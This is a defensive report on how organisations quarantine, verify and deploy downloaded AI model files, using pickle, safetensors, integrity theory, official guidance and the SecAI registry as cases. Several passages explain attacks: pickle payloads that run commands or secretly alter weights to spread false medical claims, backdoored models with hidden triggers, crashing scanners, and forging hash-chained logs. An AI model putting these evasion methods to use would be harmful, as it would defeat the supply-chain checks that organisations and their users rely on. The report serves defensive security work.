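# How organisations separate untrusted, verified and deployed model files

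## Why model files are kept at different trust levels

Most organisations download large AI models instead of training their own. The models come as sets of files, often from a public hub, a site where anyone can publish a model for others to use. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2.1 million models on one such hub, Hugging Face. These files can do harm in two ways. Some run code when a program opens them, and a model whose files are all harmless to open may still misbehave later, under conditions that nobody thought to test. Organisations that worry about either danger keep newly downloaded files in a separate store, check them there, and require a controlled step before any file enters the store that staff and products use.

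Separating files by trust level is older than AI. Software teams handle outside packages in much the same way, and the theory comes from military and commercial computing of the 1970s and 1980s. The practice is somewhat harder to apply to model files, because they are very large and because nobody can tell what a model will do from the numbers in its files.

### What arrives in a delivery

An open-weight model is one whose publisher lets anyone download its weights, the numbers set by training. A hypothetical but typical model has 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or about 16 GB. The publisher delivers it as four weight shards of about 4 GB each, a configuration file, a tokenizer file and a Python file. Each of these is a *model artefact*, meaning any file that belongs to a model as delivered, including an adapter (a small add-on set of weights). *Intake* is the process that takes an artefact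 from download to approval or rejection.

The files do different jobs when a program loads the model:

- The configuration comes first. It is a short text file with the number of layers, their width and the name of the architecture, and the loading library uses it to decide which code will build the empty model.
- The Python file supplies that code if the library does not already have it. Importing the file runs it, with all the rights of the process that does the importing.
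- The weight shards fill the empty model with numbers.
- The tokenizer file holds the table that turns text into the integers the model works on. It often comes with a template for laying out conversations, and a template language is a small programming language.

Anyone can see that the Python file is a program. The shards are the surprising case.

### Why opening a file can run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves weights by default in *pickle*, Python's own format for storing objects. The *pickle* documentation opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." A pickle file is a list of instructions that an interpreter in Python carries out to rebuild the stored object. Rebuilding an object often requires calling a function, so the format lets a file specify any function that Python can import and the arguments to pass to it.

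The documentation includes a harmless 35-byte demonstration. Its instructions fetch the function `system` from Python's `os` module, put the text `echo hello world` on a stack, wrap that text as an argument, and call the function with it. The operating system then runs the text as a command and prints "hello world". An attacker would write a different command. The file contains the function's name but not its code, which is already on the victim's machine. The interpreter is working as designed, so the attack doesn't depend on a bug.

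One defence is to restrict the names that a file may use. The same documentation shows how to write a loader that accepts only five harmless built-in types. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting restricts its loader to arrays of numbers and simple types. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, calls both restricted loaders and pickle scanners "ineffective defenses" against dedicated attackers, but it gives no failure rates.

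The article demonstrates an attack on the model itself. An attacker who hides code in a pickle file usually knows nothing about the machine that will load it, and isolation or a firewall may stop the code from stealing anything. The firm's researchers therefore targeted the model. They appended a payload to a pickle file containing GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that loading the file changed a few of the weights in memory and the model began to claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The payload checked the computer's time zone before acting, and it added less than 0.1% to the file's size. A *digest*, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes, would be the same before and after loading, because the weights are altered in memory and not on disk. The payload can also be in any other pickle file that a process loads alongside the model, so one hostile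 file can compromise a delivery that is otherwise clean.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face designed *safetensors*, a file format that holds only numerical weights and descriptive data, to replace pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text data format, and lists each array's name, number type, shape and the positions where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 2 bytes each takes up one entry in the header and 33,554,432 bytes in the numerical section. The header has no field for a function to call, so a correctly written reader finds no code to execute.

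Safetensors also has smaller rules that block other attacks. The header may not exceed 100 MB, which protects the memory of the program reading the file. Byte ranges may not overlap or leave gaps, which prevents an attacker from making a file that is also valid in a second format. The code that reads the format is about 400 lines long, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format. The developer who made that comparison of formats calls it "probably biased", but the difference in size matters because any line that parses hostile input could contain a mistake. PyTorch's maintainers accept the format's central claim, stating on PyTorch's *Safetensors* page that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code.

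Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI also commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors library. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but they did find imprecision in the specification. Two findings in Trail of Bits' full report, *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), are important for intake. First, the utility that converts PyTorch files to safetensors takes pickle as input and was itself open to arbitrary code execution, so an organisation that converts every shard on arrival has moved the danger into its converter. Second, loose rules for the JSON header could lead two programs to read the same file differently, so a scanner might approve one reading while the production loader uses another. The current specification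 forbids duplicate names in the header, but notes that some programs may not respect this rule.

In the 16 GB example, the safetensors format prevents the four shards from running code when they are loaded, provided the software that reads them is sound. The Python file is as dangerous as before. A model needs code that defines its architecture as well as weights, and that code comes either from a library the organisation already trusts or from the publisher. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the configuration can point to a class in the publisher's Python file, and the library imports that file if the user has switched on the `trust_remote_code` option.

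Other formats try to store the whole model, including its architecture, as data. Digregorio and colleagues examined frameworks that offer this and advertise it as secure. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another library for building models. Keras describes a model in a JSON file, but that file can contain Lambda layers, which can embed Python bytecode that runs on loading if safe mode is off. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. The six flaws don't affect weights-only safetensors files, but they show that a configuration file isn't safe just because it is text.

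Behaviour is the remaining problem, and here formats are of no help at all. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems*, describe poisoned models, in which someone has planted a hidden trigger during training. Such a model acts normally until the trigger appears. In the best-known demonstration, a road-sign classifier takes a stop sign for a speed limit when the sign carries a small yellow square. The weights that produce this are perfectly valid numbers. (The safetensors specification does not check for invalid ones either.)

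Smith and Ingram also point to work in which quantisation, the rounding of weights to fewer bits to save memory, triggers the planted behaviour. Quantising the 16 GB example from 2 bytes per weight to 1 produces a new file of about 8 GB with a new digest. A behavioural test passed by the original is little evidence of how the new file will behave.

### Three levels, four operations

A *trust level* records how thoroughly the organisation has checked an artefact. An *untrusted* artefact has arrived but has not yet been checked. It sits in a *quarantine store*, which no production system can read. A *verified* artefact has passed the organisation's checks and sits in a *verified store*, where users can read it but not change it. A *deployed* artefact has also passed tests with the settings of a particular service, such as a help desk, and is cleared for use in that service.

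In this report, writing means adding a file to a store or changing one already there. Reading means taking in a file's contents, including by loading or executing it. Promoting means moving an artefact to a higher trust level through a controlled step, and the *promoter* is the person or service identity with the right to do so. Revoking means withdrawing an approval.

Revoking the example model can be difficult because, by the time somebody finds a fault in it, copies may be running on dozens of machines, some of them quantised and some under another name. Deleting the file from the verified store does not remove these copies. To find them, the organisation needs a record, started at intake, that links the digest of every copy and conversion to the original.

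### Who might attack

An outside publisher chooses every byte it delivers but has no account inside the organisation. Some publishers are attackers. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of more a year later that used the same weakness in pickle.

The *toolchain* consists of the scanners, converters, build services and stores that an artefact passes through before it is used. These tools already run inside the organisation, so an attacker who controls one gains its access rights. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to Python's public package index, using the name of a component of PyTorch's test releases. Python's installer preferred the public index, so people who installed those releases got the attacker's version, which sent out user names, environment variables and files from their home directories.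 An untrusted file can also take control of a tool that opens it.

An insider misuses legitimate access rights, and a system can't distinguish this from a thief using an employee's credentials. *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, explains that limits on reading protect secrets, because nobody can leak a secret without first reading it, but they don't stop someone with write access from putting in bad data. Some trust in people and programs is therefore always necessary.

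### Biba's rules

Military computing in the 1970s had formal rules for secrecy and none for sabotage. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, supplied some. Biba divided a system into subjects, meaning active programs, and objects, meaning files and other stores of information, and gave each an integrity level, written il. Under the policy he recommended, strict integrity, three conditions hold:

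- a subject s may observe an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- a subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s);
- a subject s1 may invoke another subject s2 only if il(s2) ≤ il(s1).

Under Biba's integrity model, a program may not read anything less trusted than itself, write to anything more trusted, or invoke a more trusted program. Biba counted execution as a form of reading, because a processor reads the instructions it runs. The model fits pickle files well, since loading one can run code contained in it.

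His main theorem is that information can flow only to files at the same level or a lower one. Suppose a program p passes information from file A to file B. It can read A only if il(p) ≤ il(A), and write to B only if il(B) ≤ il(p). Hence il(B) ≤ il(A), and the same inequality holds along a chain of any number of programs and files.

Biba also described some weaker policies, two of which resemble what organisations do with models. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read and cannot rise again unless the program restarts from a clean state. Biba thought this disagreeable in practice because a program could lock itself out of its own work halfway through. The same behaviour suits an *analysis worker*, a process that opens untrusted artefacts to scan, convert, preview or test them. An organisation can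 start a fresh machine for each delivery and destroy it afterwards.

Biba's ring policy restricts writing but not reading. An organisation has roughly this policy if it guards its verified store with permissions but lets privileged programs open any file. According to MITRE, the policy blocks direct tampering, but protection from booby-trapped data and code depends on programmers' habits and on checks that users make at run time.

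Biba acknowledged limits to his integrity policy that still apply. The policy preserves the integrity level that someone outside the system has assigned to a file, even if that level is wrong. He thought program verification should deal with programs that are faulty from the start. He also considered a version that would only record contamination, and remarked that such auditing gives notice after the fact but no protection.

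### Clark and Wilson's gate

The theorem leaves no way for an outside file to become trusted. Businesses need one, because outsiders write the orders and invoices they process. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They separated constrained data, whose correctness the system must protect, from unconstrained data, which is everything from outside. Only certified procedures may change constrained data, and each user may run only particular procedures on particular data.

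They also required any procedure that accepts outside input to either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, for every possible input. To separate duties, they barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it, and required the system's list of who may run what to divide sensitive work among several people. The US standards bureau, now NIST, later held a workshop on integrity policy, where one position paper discussed implementing these rules with the technology of the day.

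These categories map closely onto model files. An artefact in quarantine is unconstrained data, one in the verified store is constrained data, and promotion is the certified procedure between them. The hard part is certifying that procedure for every possible input. A program that checks the layout of a safetensors header can meet that standard, because it can give a definite yes or no for any string of bytes. No known procedure can do the same for the behaviour of a model with 8 billion weights. An approval therefore covers only some stated properties, and a store that records only "approved" doesn't show which ones.

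### Promotion as the exception

Suppose a scanner opens one of the four shards. Because the shard is untrusted, Biba's first condition means the scanner's own level can be no higher than untrusted. The second condition then bars it from writing to the verified store, and the third bars it from ordering the promoter to act. The scanner can only leave a report at its own level. The promoter needs the verified level to write to the verified store, but at that level it may not read the shard or the report. The rules, applied strictly, therefore keep every outside model out of the verified store.

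Every working intake breaks Biba's rules somewhere, so a designer can only choose how small to make the violation. Biba's definitions treat all reading alike, but some kinds are much riskier than others. A program that copies bytes and computes a digest does the same thing whatever the file contains. A parser takes different paths depending on the contents, and a pickle loader executes instructions in the file. A safer promoter therefore never parses the artefact. It accepts one short message from the analysis worker, containing a digest and a verdict. It then copies the file, computes the digest of its own copy and rejects the file if the two digests differ. It also rejects the file if no verdict arrives, which engineers call *failing closed*. With SHA-256, a common method that produces 32-byte digests, the promoter interprets only about 33 bytes of evidence, even when the file it copies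 is 16 GB.

Separating the worker that checks files from the promoter that copies them into the verified store limits what an attacker can do. If a hostile shard takes over the worker, the attacker still cannot alter models already in the verified store or swap a file after a different worker has approved it. But the attacker can make the captured worker send the hostile file's digest with the verdict "accept". The digests then match, and the promoter copies the file across as designed. A captured worker that stays in service can approve the next delivery too, which is the practical reason for destroying workers after use.

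The scheme is therefore only as strong as the promoter or the evidence the promoter relies on, whichever is weaker. Running scanners from two makers on separate workers makes the evidence harder to forge, but even an uncompromised scanner misses some malicious files. A human approver adds less protection if they see only the scanner's report. An insider with the promoter's rights can promote a file without any evidence. Clark and Wilson address this by requiring a second person, but that fails if the two collude or one has obtained the other's credentials.

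The table gives the rights that follow from this in an ideal design; permissions in real cloud accounts are seldom so tidy.

| Trust level | Who may read | Who may write | Who may revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted (quarantine store) | Analysis workers; the promoter, only to copy bytes and compute digests | The download service, new files only; workers file their reports separately and cannot alter artefacts | Intake staff |
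| Verified (verified store) | Developers and testers; the promoter for deployment | The promoter, new versions only, after a matching digest and a second person's approval | A security officer who has no right to promote |
| Deployed (production) | The service that runs the model | A different promoter, from the verified store only | The service's operator or the security officer |

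## What official guidance asks for: the eight-country advice of March 2026

Governments now recommend something close to staged intake for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published a guide to AI supply-chain risks in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* is the copy of the joint edition published by New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ. The guide is general advice, not a binding standard, and the agencies leave each organisation to decide which measures to put first.

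### Quarantine for data, a registry for models

The advice closest to a quarantine store is in the chapter on data. The agencies tell organisations to keep data from outside on "dedicated isolated systems" and to scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Organisations should move the data to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security", which the agencies don't define.

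The agencies use "data" to mean datasets and knowledge bases. A separate chapter covers models and contains no quarantine step. In it, the agencies advise organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it, to prefer file formats that cannot execute code, and to maintain a registry of specific versions that they have verified, tested and approved. Each new version needs its own tests before approval. This registry resembles a verified store, but it could equally be a list of version numbers, with the files kept in a folder that any developer can change.

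On a literal reading of the two chapters, an organisation would download training texts to an isolated machine but could download the 16 GB example model, including its pickle shards, straight to a developer's laptop and validate it there. The models chapter refers readers to the data chapter for advice on digests and provenance, but not on quarantine. The agencies probably didn't mean to exempt models, since they also say to treat everything from the web as untrusted. A sensible reader will apply the quarantine advice to both data and models, but an auditor who holds an organisation to the exact text could not object to it downloading and validating a model on a laptop.

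### What the March revision added

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a log of the changes, lists four new sections. Two cover assessing and managing supply-chain risk, one covers quarantining and testing data, and one covers performance tests for models. The log doesn't mention the registry, but the passage on verifying models in the agency's October text, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), covers only checksums, signatures and provenance, so the registry advice is also new.

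The section on performance tests is less new than it appears from the log. The October edition already recommended testing a model at the start and periodically comparing it with expected results. In March the agencies added that this comparison is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data too, so an organisation has to protect its test sets as well as its models.

The March 2026 advice also uses quarantine more broadly than some earlier Australian advice, isolating all outside data until it passes checks. For manual imports, such as files on a USB stick, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for Data Transfers* (2023) recommends scanning the data and quarantining whatever fails until someone has reviewed it, so a harmful file that passes the scan is never quarantined.

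Whether a model file passes still depends on the scanners, and both editions of the joint guide warn that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. The October edition described scanners for malware hidden in model weights as "proven effective" against some methods of hiding it. The March edition omits that claim and tells users to assess tools themselves before relying on them, but gives no method. The agencies also cite 2025 research in which malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them.

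### Who may promote, and with what rights

The joint guidance leaves most design decisions about a quarantine store to whoever builds it. The agencies recommend least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task requires) in the chapter on software and dividing up the network in the chapter on hardware, but they apply neither principle to the quarantine system or to the tools that open files inside it. They don't specify who may move data out of isolation, whether one person's approval is enough, or whether a scanner may connect to the internet. They recommend an incident response plan for the AI supply chain, but no procedure for withdrawing an approved model version.

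Some of this is deliberate, because the agencies refer security staff to more detailed technical documents. For classified systems, for example, the security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB, 2025) requires the people who approve transfers to come from a strictly limited list, based on business need and a risk assessment, and to hold a security clearance where necessary. A company could adopt the limited list without requiring clearances.

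### Convert, verify, pass one way

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, another of the eight agencies, developed a more specific design, a standard pattern for taking in information from an untrusted source without also taking in malware. Software converts the content from a complex format to a simpler one. A separate component verifies that the result is well formed, and the result then crosses to the trusted side over a one-way link. David Tutin of Glasswall, a company that sells such equipment, credits the pattern with the idea of "transform and verify". Glasswall converts the content in software and verifies it in a reprogrammable chip.

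The argument for converting files is that nobody has to recognise the attack. A scanner looks for signs of an attack and misses any it cannot detect. A converter builds a new file from only the content the recipient needs. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes another supplier's product in these terms. Both firms have an interest in the argument, but it holds wherever the useful content is easy to separate from the rest. The verifier is separate from the converter for the same reason that a promoter is separate from an analysis worker.

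The one-way link is often a data diode. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a common design, an optical fibre connection with the transmitter removed from one end and the receiver from the other. No software fault can reverse the direction because the hardware needed to send data back is missing. The diode in that paper points outward to keep commands away from industrial equipment, whereas one used for model intake would point inward. A hostile file could still get in, but code that escaped from it could not use the link to send data out or fetch instructions. The receiving side also cannot request a missing piece of a 16 GB file, so the sender has to transmit extra data for error correction or send everything more than once.

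The NCSC is deprecating its original import and export designs, including this pattern, and will replace them over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance treats the whole path that data takes between zones as a series of functions that build confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single box between two networks can eliminate the risk. The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks, including attacks on unreported flaws, and that would suffer great harm from a breach. Converting and verifying fit easily into such a series, but an organisation should no longer cite the old pattern as the NCSC's current design.

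### How far safetensors fits the pattern

Suppose the four shards of the example model arrive as pickle files. An analysis worker loads each one and writes its arrays to a safetensors file. Because loading can run code, the worker should have no credentials and no network access. (A public conversion service had a weakness of this kind, which a later section describes.)

A second program then checks the new files on a machine that never opens pickle files. It applies the specification's header rules and can also compare every array's name and shape with what the architecture requires. Approved files then cross a diode or, in most companies, go to a promoter.

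This follows the pattern closely and removes the instructions in the pickle files. But the pattern works by discarding whatever the new format can't hold. Converting a word-processor document to plain text, for example, removes any macros. Conversion to safetensors copies the weights exactly, since changing them could damage the model, so a trigger planted in the weights survives. So does any malware that an attacker has hidden there in fragments, which the eight agencies call stegomalware. The fragments do nothing until a program reassembles them. A safetensors reader won't do that, but the Python file in the same delivery might.

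Conversion can also make an attack permanent. The payload that Trail of Bits attached to GPT-2-XL changed the model's weights in memory as the file loaded. If a converter loaded the file in the ordinary way and met the payload's conditions, it would save the changed weights. The verifier would then approve a well-formed file containing a sabotaged model, with no pickle code left for a scanner to find. A restricted loader makes this harder. Keeping the original in quarantine and recording its digest alongside the converted file's digest also helps, because investigators can then repeat the conversion.

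The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware, but warn that these methods, which alter the weights, often reduce performance. Each method also produces a new version of the model, which needs new tests under the agencies' own registry advice.

Conversion suits only some of the remaining files. A program can read the configuration and write a fresh copy containing only the expected fields, and it can do the same with the tokenizer's table. The Python file has no simpler form, so the organisation can either discard it and use code from a library it already trusts, if that library supports the architecture, or have someone read it line by line. GCSB recommends converting content that crosses a security boundary, including files inside other files, but notes that some types, such as XML, gain nothing from it. A model that arrives as safetensors is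 in much the same position, because there is no simpler format to convert it to, and the organisation can only verify it.

### The Custody Envelope Threshold

The joint guide's single base level of security applies both to a developer trying out a model on an isolated machine and to a help desk that handles customer records. In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) proposes a requirement that gets stricter the more a file can do. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody has tested its claims empirically.

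Brandes regards Microsoft's Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F), now maintained by the open-source security body OpenSSF, as the closest earlier work. S2C2F is a set of practices, arranged in maturity levels, for organisations that use open-source software. One practice, "Ingest It", covers controlling how packages, containers and other files enter the organisation. Brandes argues that S2C2F helps an organisation judge its practices but doesn't explain why the organisation would admit one kind of file directly and require an intermediary for another.

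His own scheme gives a file in a particular use four scores, each from 0 to 3. Authority (A) measures what the file could affect. Identity (I), entry path (G) and revocation (R) measure the organisation's control over it.

| Score | Authority | Identity | Entry path | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing executes or loads it | A moving target, such as "latest" | Uncontrolled public download | No inventory and no way to block it |
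| 1 | Runs in a test setting without sensitive credentials | A name whose contents can change without review | A developer's download with limited checks | Manual removal from known places |
| 2 | Runs in a build system or controlled service with some internal access | Pinned to a version or digest | An internal mirror, proxy or catalogue | Central blocking or replacement |
| 3 | Can affect production, credentials or the behaviour of a served model | Pinned, with signatures, provenance or enforced policy behind it | Only a governed process with scanning, approval and logs | Central record of uses, rapid blocking and an audit trail |

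An organisation can defend admitting the file directly if min(I, G, R) ≥ A. The shortfall is D = A − min(I, G, R), or zero if that is negative. The rule uses the minimum rather than an average because strength in one respect doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a signed file is still a problem if nobody can find the machines that run it.

In the sandbox, a developer downloads the example model by name, looks it over informally and runs it without credentials. In production, the model answers customers. The scores are illustrative.

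| Use of the example model | A | I | G | R | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, downloaded by name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Production, handled the same way | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Production, after staged intake, with no central record of running copies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with the Python file removed and authority read as 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Brandes gives a model that needs the publisher's code in production the same four scores as the second row. He predicts that a closely regulated organisation would take such a model only through a vendor's catalogue or managed platform. The organisation in the third row has pinned and signed every file and built a governed intake, but it falls short because it cannot list the running copies.

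The last row depends on a judgement that the scale doesn't settle. Removing the publisher's code seems to reduce the model's authority, and Brandes treats such code as raising it. But his definition of level 3 includes anything that can affect "model-serving behavior", and weights do that even without code. So one careful person could score a model 2 and another could score it 3, and only one of them would admit it. Brandes acknowledges that a single point can change the answer in another of his examples, which he attributes to an incomplete description of the use.

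Brandes also claims that organisations under repeated scrutiny tend to converge on this rule. An obvious counterexample is the habit of pasting a command that downloads and immediately runs an installation script, which combines high authority with almost no control. He replies that this persists where nobody enforces an admission policy, and that it would count against his claim only if closely scrutinised organisations allowed it in important production systems. He could use that reply to explain away any result if he decided afterwards which organisations were under scrutiny, so his study plan requires scoring scrutiny first, using signs such as regulation and formal audits. He had coded no observations when he registered the plan. He also chose his six main cases because their outcomes visibly differ, which makes them weak evidence for the theory.

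The rule is more useful than the prediction for someone designing an intake. It adds two things to the official advice. It makes the required checks depend on the intended use, so moving a model from the sandbox to production requires a new decision even if the file has not changed. It also gives revocation the same weight as identity and entry path. The numbers are best used to prompt discussion, since nobody has shown that different people would assign the same ones.

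The scheme does not score a model's behaviour, which Brandes leaves to separate checks, so a model with a planted trigger can get full marks for custody. It also does little to address compromised tools. An entry path scores 3 if it has scanning, approval, access controls and logs, even if the scanner is not isolated and the person who requested the model also approves it. An organisation could therefore give its entry path full marks while an attacker controlled the scanner.

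## A staged store step by step: the open-source SecAI quarantine and registry

SecAI is an open-source system for running AI models on a single machine. Its documentation is detailed enough to check whether the design is exposed to an attacker who controls the scanner, a problem that Brandes's scores miss. The developers, SecAI-Hub, split the work between two programs. SecAI-Hub's *ai-quarantine* describes the program that checks incoming models, and its *ai-model-registry* describes the one that tracks which models may run. Both functions are also part of SecAI-Hub's larger project *SecAI OS*, a version of Linux for people who want to use AI without cloud services.

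SecAI is a small project, with 151 recorded code changes to the operating system. Its documentation describes a design but is not evidence that the design stops attacks. SecAI is a useful example because it covers every step from download to revocation.

The pipeline would reject the example model in its original form because the four shards are pickle files. It accepts safetensors files, GGUF files and folders for diffusion models, which generate images. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The pipeline has no conversion stage, so someone would first have to open the pickle files on another machine, without SecAI's protections. Suppose instead that the publisher also offers the model as one GGUF file of about 16 GB. A GGUF file holds the weights, the tokenizer and the settings, and llama.cpp has its own code for the architecture,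 so the organisation can leave out the publisher's Python file.

### Five states and one token

The registry gives every artefact one of five states. A program changes the state by sending the registry a request.

| State | Meaning | Request that sets it | Can the runtime get the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired | Received, not yet scanned | acquire | No |
| Quarantined | Being scanned | quarantine | No |
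| Trusted | Approved for use | promote | Yes |
| Revoked | Approval withdrawn | revoke | No |
| Deleted | File removed, record kept | delete | No |

The runtime, which runs models, looks up a model's location on disk in the registry, which returns it only if the model is trusted. In the terms used so far, acquired and quarantined files are both untrusted, while "trusted" covers both verified and deployed, because SecAI has no further test between approval and use. A company that wanted to try the model with its help desk's settings first would have to add that step itself.

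All five requests require the same service token, a long random string that the caller sends with each request. The registry has no user accounts, so it accepts a valid token from anyone. If the operator hasn't set up a token, the registry refuses every change unless someone has turned on a development mode that SecAI-Hub warns against using in production. Listing models and looking up their locations require no token, but by default the registry accepts connections only from its own machine.

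### The checks in order

A program that SecAI-Hub calls the watcher monitors the quarantine folder. When a file appears, it runs seven checks:

1. **Source.** The watcher compares the download address with a list of approved prefixes. A prefix that covers one publisher's page admits only that publisher's models, while one that covers a whole hub admits everybody's.
2. **Format.** It checks the file's header and rejects pickle files.
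3. **Digest.** It computes the file's SHA-256 digest and compares it with a *pinned* digest, one that the operator has recorded in advance. For files from a local disk it uses trust on first use, which means accepting the first copy and comparing later ones with it. This detects a later change but is no help if the first copy was bad.
4. **Signature.** It checks a cryptographic signature "where available", which suggests that an unsigned file can continue.
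5. **Static scans.** Several tools inspect the file without running the model. Some look for code that would run on loading, and others look for unusual patterns in the weights.
6. **Trial run.** The watcher starts llama.cpp's server program, sends the model 41 adversarial prompts, looks for more than 50 danger patterns and shuts the server down.
7. **Diffusion checks.** For image models, it checks the configuration and components, and looks for symbolic links, which can direct a program to files outside the model's folder. The example model has no need of this stage.

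The trial run is the only stage that tests behaviour, and it will miss a planted trigger that appears in none of its 41 prompts. Because the project is open source, an attacker can also run the test on a malicious model before publishing it. SecAI-Hub gives 22 prompts in ten categories for the operating system's version of this stage, so the two versions may differ or one document may be out of date.

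The example model might not finish the test. The service has a 4 GB memory limit, a quarter of the file's size. llama.cpp can read weights from disk as it needs them, so the model may still run, but slowly. The watcher waits only 120 seconds for the server to start, so an operator would probably have to raise both the memory limit and the timeout.

If the file passes, the watcher sends the registry a promotion request with the model's name, filename and digest. The registry computes its own digest of the file and refuses the request if the two differ, which catches a file that changed after the watcher computed its digest. The watcher also saves a record next to the model with its source, the scanner versions, the result of each stage and a digest of the policy in force. No step requires a person's approval, which SecAI-Hub presents as an advantage because users never have to run security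 tools themselves.

### Two failed intakes

Suppose the operator pinned the example's digest, and the publisher has since replaced the file at the same address. When the new file arrives in the quarantine folder, the watcher computes a different digest and fails the file at the third check. The log records the filename, the new digest and the time. The watcher then deletes the file, as it does with every rejected artefact.

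A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the publisher corrected a mistake, an attacker swapped the file or the download was damaged. The operator can't compare the two versions because the rejected one is gone, and downloading it again won't recover it if someone has since changed the file back. Deleting rejected files saves disk space and removes a hazard, but an organisation that investigates attacks would do better to keep them in a locked part of quarantine for a few weeks.

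In the other intake the digest matches, but a scanner crashes halfway through the file. The outcome depends partly on which of SecAI-Hub's two ready-made policies is in use, the one for production or the one for development. If a scanner is missing, the production policy fails closed, meaning it rejects the file. The development policy logs a warning and continues if the missing scanner is optional. SecAI-Hub doesn't discuss crashes separately, but its general rule is to reject a file that fails at any stage. The production policy should therefore reject this file, provided the code counts a crash as a failure.

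Anyone adopting the software should test that proviso. An attacker can construct a file that crashes a particular scanner, and a carelessly written program may treat the crash as a clean scan, letting the file through without the attacker having to hide anything in it.

Because the system fails closed, one faulty scanner update can block every new model until somebody fixes it. A team with a deadline may be tempted to switch to the development policy, which also drops the requirement for a trial run. The full operating system makes this harder by keeping its policy files read-only while it runs. In other installations, the switch takes a few lines in a text file. The policy digest saved with each model would help an auditor later find every model the team approved under the weaker rules, but SecAI-Hub describes no rule that would make the registry reject those models.

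### The hash-chained log

The watcher's log is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the digest of the previous entry. The three entries below use invented digests, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Event | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A promoted | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | Model B failed a scan | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Model C promoted | 9c07 | d25e |

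If someone edits entry 2 to read "Model B promoted", its digest changes, say to 31b8, but entry 3 still contains the old digest, 9c07. A program that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch and reports that the log is invalid.

A more careful attacker would also replace 9c07 with 31b8 in entry 3. That changes the digest of entry 3, but no later entry records it, so the forged log passes. Anyone can do this to a chain of any length by recomputing every link after the edit, which requires no secret key. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain of two entries.

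The remedy is to copy the latest digest regularly to a machine that the log's writer cannot change. If an auditor had d25e on file elsewhere, both forgeries would be obvious. The verification command that SecAI-Hub documents takes only the log's location, so it has no outside value to check against. It does return the number of entries, which would expose a deletion to anyone who had recorded the earlier count. Without an outside copy of the digest, the log can reveal accidental damage and clumsy edits, but not tampering by an attacker who has taken over the watcher, because the watcher writes the log.

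### Why revocation keeps the record

Suppose a researcher finds a planted trigger in the example model three months after approval. The operator revokes the model, and the registry stops giving the runtime its location. The registry keeps the model's digest, source, scanner versions and scan results. The operator can use the digest to search other machines for copies, and the scan results show which tools missed the problem. If the registry erased the entry, the same file could be resubmitted and look new.

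The record still has gaps. The promotion time field holds the time of the latest state change, so revoking a model overwrites its approval date, which an investigator then has to find in the logs. None of the documented fields links a converted or quantised copy to its original. An 8 GB version of the example would have its own digest and entry, so if the original were revoked, the copy would stay trusted until somebody remembered to revoke it too.

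Revocation also takes effect only when the runtime next requests the model, so a process that has already loaded the weights can keep using them until it restarts. The operating system limits this delay by restarting its model-running processes between sessions.

An operator can promote a revoked model again, which helps if the revocation was a mistake. When an entry is deleted, the registry removes the file, keeps the record and blocks promotion. SecAI-Hub doesn't require a second person for either kind of change.

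### Who holds the promotion token

SecAI-Hub tells operators to give the token to the watcher, either as a setting or in a file, and the watcher includes it in each promotion request. The sample command for running the watcher in a container (an isolated package of software) gives that one container the quarantine folder, write access to the registry's folder and the token. The same service therefore handles untrusted files and promotes them, which a staged store is supposed to prevent.

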